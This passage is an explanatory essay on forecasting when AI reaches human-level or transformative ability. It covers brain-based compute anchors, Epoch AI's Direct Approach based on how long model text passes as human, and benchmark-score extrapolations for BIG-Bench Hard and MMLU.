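Byrnes also disagreed with Carlsmith about how much computing is needed to match the brain. He preferred the lowest values in Carlsmith's ranges, which are 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 signals per second and 1 FLOP per signal. He thought the requirement might be lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program can do the brain's job without simulating its cells. He regarded 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit, which is equivalent to 3×10¹³ parameters under Cotra's conversion.

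In December 2025, he added an illustration from video games. Programs that let a PC play games written for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. A programmer who wanted to copy the console's behaviour perfectly needed a processor of about 3 gigahertz, 1,000 times the speed of the console's own. The analogy shows how much computing power unnecessary detail can require, but it isn't evidence of how much of the brain's detail is unnecessary.

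### Sparse models

Cotra's conversion assumes that a network uses all its parameters on every input. She acknowledges exceptions in both directions. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters, while GShard, a Google model, used only a small part of its network on each token. Developers call models like GShard sparse, or mixture-of-experts, models. For a sparse model, the N in the 6ND rule is the number of parameters used on each token rather than the total.

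It isn't obvious whether to compare synapses with a model's total parameters or only with those it uses for each token. The total is the natural choice for storage, but the number in use is closer to Cotra's reasoning, which starts from computation. The brain also seems rather sparse. If each synapse carries a signal once every ten seconds, only about one in 40 carries one in the quarter of a second it takes a person to read a token.

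Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, estimated the cost of a brain-sized sparse model in a discussion after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025. Another participant had called GPT-4.5 a small fraction of the brain's size and suggested that one to four more orders of magnitude might close the gap in how well models generalise. Nesov considered a model with 250 trillion parameters, about the same as his figure for the number of synapses in the brain. One in 32 parameters, or about 8 trillion, would be active on each token.

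He estimated that such a model should train on about 350 tokens per active parameter. He started with a ratio of 40 for a dense model, from Meta's experiments with Llama 3. He multiplied this by six because sparse models need more tokens per active parameter, and by 1.5 because the best ratio seems to rise with compute. Training the model would take 2,700 trillion tokens and about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, on a computing system costing $300 billion with the hardware he expected in 2029. The 6ND rule gives a slightly lower figure of 1.3×10²⁹ FLOP.

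Nesov's figure is about one twenty-fifth of the compute required for a dense model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. It is also about 600,000 times GPT-3's compute, so a brain-sized model is again within Finnveden's range. This new agreement is no more meaningful than the old one, because the match appeared under the 2020 scaling law, disappeared under the Chinchilla law and returned with a different network design, while nothing about the brain or the benchmarks changed. A sparse model is also weaker than a dense one with the same total number of parameters, so the two can't be used interchangeably as thresholds for human-level performance.

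### What evolution contributes

People learn from far less text than a model of comparable size would need. The dense model with one parameter per synapse would need about five million times as many tokens as a 30-year-old has heard, even by the upper end of Teahan and Cleary's estimate. Reading them at four tokens a second would take about 32 million years. Nesov thought that even his sparse model would need more natural text than there is. He suggested that the brain must somehow produce much of its own training material, since people blind from birth still develop normal intelligence.

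The gap in compute is just as large. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a 20-year-old's brain has done about 6×10²³ FLOP in its lifetime, only twice as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-4 took about 30 times as much as the brain's total. If lifetime learning were the right comparison, models should have caught up with people some years ago.

A common explanation is that evolution did most of the training. On this view, a baby's brain resembles a model that has already learned a great deal, and a fair comparison would include its ancestors' experience. Cotra allowed for this in several ways. Her "evolution anchor" estimate counts the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Another estimate bases the number of parameters on the number of bytes in the human genome and assumes that each data point takes years of experience.

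Byrnes doubts that evolution built in that much. He thinks the brain's learning system has some finely tuned details, but no more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. The genome's size gives this view some support. At about 750 megabytes, the genome is far too small to specify 2×10¹⁴ synapses individually, although it could hold a very good learning method and many instincts.

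Byrnes reports another explanation, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Under Chinchilla scaling, a network the size of the brain ought to learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before they could benefit. On this account, the brain is a very large network trained on very little data. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because people's skills tend to level off with practice and partly because the brain may use learning rules to which the Chinchilla law doesn't apply.

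If Shulman is right, brain size is a poor target for developers, because a network trained on so little data for its size is far from compute-optimal. If evolution did much of the training instead, the adult brain's size shows what the finished system needs but shows little about the resources required to create it.

### Yudkowsky's critique and the record since 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. According to Scott Alexander, who described the dispute in *Biological Anchors* and again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations irrelevant. He argued that nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane from trends in existing machines, and that a forecast of AI based on 2020 methods might fail in the same way. He also argued that if those methods would take until the 2050s to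 succeed, researchers would probably find better ones first.

In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run a mind equivalent to a person's on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes thinks that chip's 16 megabytes of memory could not hold enough knowledge. But a reader can reject the claim about the 286 and still accept the objection behind it, that the brain shows one way to build an intelligent system and doesn't set a minimum size for others.

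In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that sceptics had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits. Those limits were wide. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra put 90% of her weight on her various biological estimates and the other 10% on the possibility that all of them were much too low. Karnofsky's defence is sensible for a forecaster who wants to know whether transformative AI is possible this century, but it doesn't support the claim that models will match humans at one particular size.

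Alexander found in 2026 that Cotra's forecast had failed mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms, a reason unrelated to the brain. She had expected transformative AI around the 2050s, and by 2022 had moved her estimate to 2040. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate, but she expected algorithms to become more efficient by only about 30% a year, reducing the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's data put the improvement at about 200% a year, which means efficiency tripled annually.

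The low figure came largely from the 16-month halving time that Branwen had also used, which Hernandez and Brown measured on image-recognition models. Cotra expected progress on a transformative model to be slower still, because researchers couldn't optimise directly for a task that no model could yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. With gains in hardware and spending included, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Over five years, that compounds to 140,000-fold growth instead of about 600-fold. When John Crox reran Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's numbers, the forecast moved to 2030.

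Alexander viewed the brain estimates more favourably. He judged the most plausible one to be a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, and found that using it alone barely changed the forecast. He also argued that the shortest horizon was already ruled out, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that existing models could do most tasks that take people seconds. This argument confuses the time a task takes a person, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model trained mostly one token at a time can complete tasks that take a person hours, so its horizon can't be inferred from METR's results.

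Alexander's broader defence is that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go. This relies on an impression of the remaining distance. He acknowledged that the result might have been luck. He also concluded that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted had not arrived by 2026, but that Yudkowsky's argument for dates earlier than the 2050s had been basically right.

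Faster algorithmic progress also weakens the link between human-level performance and brain size. Cotra's lowest median, 10³¹ FLOP, assumes 2020 methods. If methods for the relevant tasks became three times as efficient every year until 2026, the same result would take about 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP. A dense model trained with that much compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 11 trillion parameters, or roughly one for every 18 synapses in the human brain.

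## Epoch AI's estimate from how long model text passes as human

The forecasts so far took their thresholds from human loss, benchmark scores or the size of the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, instead proposed using the length of text a model can write before an expert can tell that no person wrote it. Barnett called this the Direct Approach because it derives an estimate from a scaling law without an analogy to the brain. Epoch AI later used the approach in its forecasts of transformative AI.

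Barnett had tried a simpler method in 2021, when he extended a trend in perplexity to an estimate of human level. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the Direct Approach, he explained that he had in effect treated the entropy of text as human level, and that under the Chinchilla law a model needs infinite compute to get its loss that low. A usable threshold had to be slightly above the irreducible loss, and he needed a way to decide how far above.

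His solution assumes that indistinguishability implies competence, an idea behind Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950. If experts can't tell a model's mathematics papers from human ones, the model must be at least as good as the mathematicians, because any weakness would help the experts identify it. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs an average of 250 moves to tell apart from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

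### The evidence in each token

An ideal judge knows the probability of every possible next token in human text, p, and in the model's text, q. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that the text is human by that token's p ÷ q. A token with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 multiplies those odds by 1.5.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If a person wrote the text, the judge's average gain per token is

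D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human text and the model. It is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The same quantity appears when the loss is split in two:

loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) × ln p(x) + D(p‖q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of human text. If the irreducible loss equals this entropy, the reducible loss equals the KL divergence, as Henighan and colleagues noted in 2020. A model's reducible loss is then the evidence an ideal judge gains from each token.

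Suppose the reducible loss is 0.25 nats per token, about what the published Chinchilla law gives for Chinchilla. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or 4.61, nats of evidence. Dividing 4.61 by 0.25 gives 18.4, or about 19 tokens, which is 13 or 14 words.

### From a length to an amount of compute

Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens the judge needs. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach each loss. The table uses the published Chinchilla law and assumes compute-optimal training.

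| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs for odds of 100 to 1 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19 | 5×10²³ |
| 0.1 | 47 | 2×10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 461 | 7×10³² |
| 0.001 | 4,606 | 2×10³⁹ |

Under this law, reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.15. Doubling the length of text a model can write and still pass as human therefore takes about 90 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute.

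Barnett and Besiroglu's graph uses a weaker standard of 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The judge stops after gaining 2.20 nats of evidence in either direction and picks the wrong side one time in ten. The average net gain is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats, so the expected number of tokens is 1.76 divided by the reducible loss.

### Adjusting for human judges

No human judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people draw the same conclusions as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant factor:

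log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(p ÷ q) ÷ slowdown

A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. Epoch AI also considered a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence but uses that part perfectly. A judge who notices one token in 50 also needs 50 times as many tokens on average.

To measure the slowdown, the report proposes an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Barnett and Besiroglu instead used a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the median answer as 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290, and calls this estimate perhaps the most subjective number in the forecast.

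As a rough check, Barnett also suggested that a reader who thinks Chinchilla could write coherently at the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but below 50. This relies on the reader's impression of one model's writing rather than a guess about judges.

The choice greatly affects the result. Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The next table applies the published law to a paper of that length, at 90% confidence.

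| Slowdown | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0003 | 4×10⁴² |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1×10³⁶ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2×10³¹ |
| 290 | 0.09 | 4×10²⁶ |

Between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the poll, the answer changes by more than nine orders of magnitude.

### The resulting distribution

The staff also estimated the length of text a model must be able to write to be transformative. They used scientific papers as the reference point because Epoch AI considered automating science the most likely way for software to transform the economy. Their 15th percentile was 3,129 tokens and their 85th was 141,714, which puts the median at about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers.

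The median length and the median slowdown together give about 10³⁵ FLOP. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from roughly 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP, even if the scaling law is treated as exact. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude, and theirs is hardly narrower. They could reasonably reply that experiments can narrow it, since measuring the slowdown to within a factor of two either way would cut the slowdown's contribution to the spread to about four orders of magnitude.

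The low end included amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow, so its absence counted against values slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP as well as those below it. Just deleting everything below that point would have left a sudden jump in probability there.

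### Why they call it an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as the most compute that transformative AI should need. A model must be competent to pass as human, but it can also be competent in ways that don't resemble a person. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no person would choose. Developers may also find ways to train a capable model that use less compute than having it imitate people.

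Imitation can even demand abilities that the human writer doesn't have. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that predicts the text in order has to factor the number, which may be infeasible. Similarly, a model has to predict results that a scientist had already seen before reporting them.

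Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" because it holds only if the scaling law and the other assumptions do. In an invited review, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) recommended publication but wanted the report to state more prominently that its result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

A reader of Barnett's later essay, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, objected that Epoch AI was using an upper bound as if it were a best estimate. The reader put the distribution's peak at about 10³⁵ FLOP but thought 10²⁹ more plausible, because developers would move on from imitation to something more efficient. Barnett replied that the distribution wasn't his overall view. His own estimate was centred on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

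### Whether the fitted floor is the entropy of text

The Chinchilla law's irreducible loss is a constant fitted to a few hundred training runs. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* argued that this constant measures only the limit of one network design, trained in one way on one dataset. Barnett agreed that even an unlimited model of this kind might not reach the true entropy, partly because it predicts from a limited amount of earlier text. He still thought the constant should correspond to the entropy if the range of possible models was broad enough.

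The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the scaling law's constant. At the median slowdown, a paper-length text requires a reducible loss of 0.017 nats, which is less than the constant's standard error of 0.03 nats in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. If the true entropy were 0.02 nats below the constant and the loss levelled off at the constant, an expert could tell even an infinitely large model's text from human text after about 4,700 tokens, and no amount of compute would let a model write a paper that passes as human.

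The gap may be much bigger. The fitted constant is 0.13 bits per character (about 0.39 nats per token) above the top of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for web text. If that gap were real and permanent, the same expert would need only about 240 tokens. But if larger models can learn what the fit treated as irreducible, their loss will fall below the constant and the formula will no longer apply.

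### Extending the law to 10³¹ FLOP and beyond

The estimate of 2×10³¹ FLOP for an average paper is about 40 million times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Sempere pointed out that the scaling law has four adjustable constants besides the irreducible loss, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law continues to hold.

The estimate depends heavily on the constants in the Chinchilla law. In the 2024 correction, reducible loss falls faster with compute, which lowers the estimate for an average paper from 2×10³¹ to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. At the median length of 21,000 tokens, the estimate drops from about 10³⁵ to 3×10³² FLOP. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) reran Epoch AI's published code with the corrected constants and also found earlier dates for transformative AI.

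The way Epoch AI's interactive model allows for errors in the constants is questionable. Each exponent has a standard deviation of 0.05, and Epoch AI describes no correlation between the exponents and the other constants. Lowering only the data exponent by that amount, from 0.28 to 0.23, triples Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss to about 0.74 nats, far from what DeepMind measured. Some of the simulated laws must therefore contradict the data used to fit the original law.

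The law also describes general web text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett notes that exponents look similar across many kinds of data, and suggests correcting for the difference by, for example, adding two orders of magnitude. A commenter on the original post argued that even with this correction, average loss could keep falling without any improvement in scientific ability. Developers have probably used nearly all the scientific papers they can get, so new training text may have little to do with science. Barnett agreed that he needed scaling laws for scientific tasks and said he had no such data.

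### Whether passing as human shows competence

The assumption is most convincing with an ideal judge, and adjusting for human judges weakens it. At a slowdown of 53, a paper that passes as human still gives an ideal judge about 93 nats of evidence that a model wrote it, which leaves room for serious mistakes. In the earlier example of a token that depends on following an argument, the model's loss was 3.2 nats higher than a careful reader's, so the paper could contain 29 such tokens. If they are the decisive steps in a proof, a slow judge might accept a worthless paper.

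Sempere also disliked the constant slowdown because a judge who knew about it could correct for it by giving each piece of evidence more weight. He thought it more likely that people misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. The version in which judges overlook part of the evidence avoids the objection about correction, because judges can't give more weight to evidence they didn't notice.

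He also worried about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like an image generator that draws a strange hand. The loss is a poor guide to such mistakes because it measures how well the model predicts human text, not how human its own text looks. If a model is perfect except that one token in 100 is gibberish, its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, which suggests that a judge needs 461 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. But the judge can identify the model from the first piece of gibberish, which appears after 100 tokens on average.

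Cao and Vempala provide a bound that covers this case. It limits the advantage of any judge who reads k tokens, meaning how much more often the judge calls the model's text artificial than human text:

advantage ≤ √(k × KL divergence per token ÷ 2)

A judge who is right 90% of the time about both kinds of text has an advantage of 0.8. Over 5,600 tokens, no judge can reach that advantage if the divergence is below 0.00023 nats per token. That threshold is close to the 0.0003 nats that the Direct Approach requires for an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same throughout and that one long sample represents the whole. They accept that real language is neither, but the bound doesn't need this assumption.

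Cao and Vempala also prove that, in principle, minimising next-token loss is enough to make a model's text indistinguishable from human text to any judge of limited size. If a judge could tell them apart, a developer could use its verdicts to adjust the model's probabilities and lower the loss. So if making the model slightly larger hardly lowers the loss, no such judge can exist. The proof applies to recurrent networks trained to the lowest loss possible for their size, and the running time it allows grows at least exponentially with k. The proof supports the reasoning behind the Direct Approach, but not any particular estimate of the compute needed.

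The length of a text may not reflect the length of the task. One commenter noted that an equation describing nature may be very short, even though finding it requires keeping many things in mind. Another pointed out that most science requires looking at the world. Barnett accepted this and said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, an ability that might not be enough to transform science or the economy.

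### Revisions and later results

In his first post, Barnett gave a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper bound. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though better than the alternatives. In July 2023, Epoch AI changed its interactive model to allow for the possibility that the estimate is an upper bound. The model now multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ FLOP and the estimate by five-sevenths, so 10³⁵ becomes about 10³².

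The estimated dates for transformative AI have changed more than the method behind them. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports an early median of 2036. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, and its last published median is 2029. Using inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament, Hadshar got 2065 from forecasters chosen for their past accuracy and 2052 from experts. Growth in spending affected the dates most, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress, so the dates are a poor test of the Direct Approach itself.

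Models' performance on long tasks is a better measure of their ability than how long their text passes as human. At the median slowdown, the published law implies that an expert could identify GPT-4's text after about 660 tokens. For the 5×10²⁸ FLOP run that one forecaster expects by 2028, the figure is about 2,200 tokens, less than half an average paper, though better algorithms would raise it. A person writing 15 words a minute would produce that much in under two hours, but METR's tests have already shown models completing tasks that take people many hours.

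The comparison is loose because METR measures working time and the Direct Approach counts tokens. It fits the claim that the figure is an upper bound, and suggests that the bound is well above what many long tasks require. This is probably because developers now also train models on whether they complete a task, so the models can succeed without writing as a person would. Barnett's critics gave this reason in 2023.

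## Epoch AI's forecast of BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU scores

Barnett and Besiroglu's method relies on a guess about how quickly people recognise a model's writing. A forecast of benchmark scores is easier to check, because later models can be scored on the same tests. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen fitted curves to the scores of dozens of models and tested this approach by leaving the largest models out of the fit.

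Owen used two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench. MMLU is the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. BIG-Bench has 204 tasks, which its 450 contributors believed were too hard for the models of 2022, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). Owen based his main forecast on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks that include counting objects, working out dates and recognising sarcasm.

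### One compute axis for 36 models

Owen's data covered 11 model designs in 36 sizes, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. The models' developers had split compute differently between model size and amount of training text. Owen adjusted for this as Finnveden did for PaLM, by using a scaling law to estimate each model's loss. He then calculated the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split, which he called scaled compute.

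The published Chinchilla law shows what this conversion does.

| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Scaled compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1×10²³ | 1.2×10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 5.9×10²³ | 5×10²³ |
| PaLM | 2.5×10²⁴ | 7×10²³ |

PaLM took four times as much compute to train as Chinchilla, but its value on the scaled axis is only about 1.4 times as high. The axis measures estimated loss, expressed in FLOP. It doesn't account for the quality of the training text, training after the next-token stage, or how long a model runs to produce an answer.

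Owen then fitted a sigmoid to the scores, as Finnveden had done for GPT-3's tasks. Owen preferred curves with few adjustable constants because he had only tens of data points for each task.

### Predicting the models he had hidden

Owen backtested the curve by removing the models with the most scaled compute, fitting it to the rest and comparing its predictions with the removed models' scores. The mean error was 6 percentage points when he predicted average benchmark performance one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it grew when he extrapolated further.

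A small error in a score can correspond to a large error in compute. For example, if a score follows a sigmoid that rises from 50% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute, an error of 6 points near 80% means the compute estimate is off by a factor of three or four.

The method also needs models that already score above chance. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and tested four sizes of GPT-3 on it. The three smaller models scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. A curve fitted to the three smaller models would have been almost flat and would not have predicted the largest model's score.

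Individual tasks were harder to predict than averages across tasks. Owen's error was below 10% on more than half of them but much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. Even so, his predictions beat both chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

The backtest is good evidence that the method worked on models built in much the same way at different scales. Its data ended before developers found another way to raise scores, so it couldn't test how well the method would work after that.

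### The first models above 80%

Owen estimated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, a score he called human-level, at about 6×10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, or 190 times GPT-3's actual training compute. He gave them about a 90% chance of doing so by 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

GPT-4 appears to have been the first model to score above 80%. OpenAI released it in March 2023, three months before Owen published his forecast. OpenAI reported no BIG-Bench score because, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data. Google tested GPT-4 in November 2023 and published the result the next month in *Gemini* (2023), its report on a new family of models.

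| Model | Score on BIG-Bench Hard, with three worked examples | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 77.7% | 7×10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 83.1% | 2×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.6% | 5×10²⁵ |

The estimate for PaLM 2 comes from leaked figures for its size and data, and the one for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Both are estimates of total compute rather than scaled compute, but a model's scaled compute cannot exceed its total if the scaling law is right. GPT-4 therefore passed the threshold with at most a third of the compute in Owen's central forecast.

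That is a fairly small miss, but the leaked test questions may have raised GPT-4's score, which also depends on the prompt. The worked examples in Google's test showed the model how to reason step by step. *Orca* (2023), a report on a smaller model trained on GPT-4's explanations, gives results for the multiple-choice tasks without examples or step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model scored 49.7%, 26% below GPT-4 in relative terms, so GPT-4 scored about 67%.

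If the illustrative sigmoid passes through 80% at Owen's 6×10²⁵ FLOP, its value at GPT-4's compute is 74%. GPT-4 scored 9 points higher than that in Google's test and 7 points lower in Orca's, so whether the forecast was too cautious or too optimistic depends on the prompt.

Gemini Ultra seems to confirm the forecast better, but the evidence is partly circular. Google had tried to remove test questions from the model's training data, and the model passed 80% at almost exactly the predicted compute. However, Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for Gemini Ultra as low-precision and derived it partly from the model's benchmark scores, so higher scores would have led to a higher estimate.

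### Whose score counts as human

Epoch AI's summary of the study gives no reason for choosing 80% as the human level, although BIG-Bench has human scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a team of experts attempted every task to check the questions and provide a baseline.

Suzgun and colleagues used those scores to select BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how they dropped every task on which a model had already beaten the average rater, along with tasks that had too few examples, no human score or a complicated scoring method. This left 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater. The selection may have made later progress look faster, because early models probably failed some of the chosen tasks for minor reasons, such as an unhelpful prompt.

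A forecaster could set the threshold at the average rater's score or the best rater's. On the illustrative curve, lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% cuts the compute needed by a factor of six. Raising it from 80% to 90% multiplies the compute by 15, and raising it from 80% to 95% multiplies it by nearly 180.

A model can also have a high average score and still trail people on some tasks. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that GPT-4 matched or beat people on 17 of the 23 tasks. By that count, GPT-4 trailed people on the other six, although its average was above Owen's threshold.

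The choice of human baseline makes an even bigger difference on MMLU. Workers on a crowdsourcing site scored 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score where an exam published one, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess for the other subjects, rather than testing experts. GPT-3 had beaten the crowd workers by 2020. Gemini Ultra, trained with roughly 160 times as much compute as GPT-3, was the first model to pass the expert estimate, in December 2023.

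People do not always agree with the official answers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) retested people on nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement. Participants gave the official answer between 45% and 88% of the time, and on one test they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. On tests like these, a model can beat the human score by learning which answers the test's writers preferred.

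BIG-Bench Hard has since stopped being useful for comparing leading models. By February 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and developers had begun leaving the benchmark out of their reports, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and that some questions have shortcuts. In a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, for example, three "L" commands always meant a triangle.

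Kazemi and colleagues replaced each BIG-Bench Hard task with a harder one that tests similar skills. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% on the new version and the best reasoning model 44.8%, using a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest task scores. The researchers kept making the tasks harder until two Google models scored below 70%, so the low scores partly result from the design. The results still suggest that a model can pass 80% on BIG-Bench Hard while falling well short of human-level general reasoning.

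### Why pretraining compute predicts less than it did

The gap between those two kinds of model is hard to explain by parameter count and training tokens. Developers make reasoning models by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure makes successful approaches more likely. The finished model reasons at length in writing before it answers.

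Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The same performance then took roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

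OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If so, a forecaster using Owen's compute axis would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

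Using more computation to answer each question can also raise a score without further training. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with five worked examples, and 90.04% when it wrote out 32 attempts at each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Google's claim that the model passed the expert score depends on the second method. With the first, the model scored 6 points below the experts and almost 3 below GPT-4.

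The choice of training text can have a similar effect. *Gemini* reports that a hundred additional training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, compared with 87.8% in Google's main result. A hundred steps are a negligible part of a large training run. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different numbers of examples in the prompt.

This doesn't mean pretraining has stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did as well as the trend predicted or better, but developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

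Those ways of improving models with less compute may not last. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that reasoning training could keep growing for little more than a year, because it would soon take up a large share of the total compute budget. Compute might then become a better predictor again, but a forecaster would have to count all of it. If a large model generates training text for a small one, it is debatable whether the large model's training compute belongs in the small model's total.

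### A common scale for capability

Another approach is to leave compute out and estimate each model's ability from its scores alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula only, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

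The researchers fit all these numbers together by computer so that the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65.

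The main advantage is that a chain of overlapping benchmarks can track progress over a long period, whereas any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method, with newer data and different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

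Forecasts that extrapolate a trend over time can also be wrong when methods change. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend using only data from before September 2024, the forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They also found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, but this result is only suggestive, because their test gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no speed-up.

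The scale doesn't include compute, so it can't show how much compute a given level of capability requires. Ho and colleagues estimated that relationship separately, using three families of Llama models. They found that capability rises by about 0.168 units each time compute is multiplied by e (2.718), or about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase.

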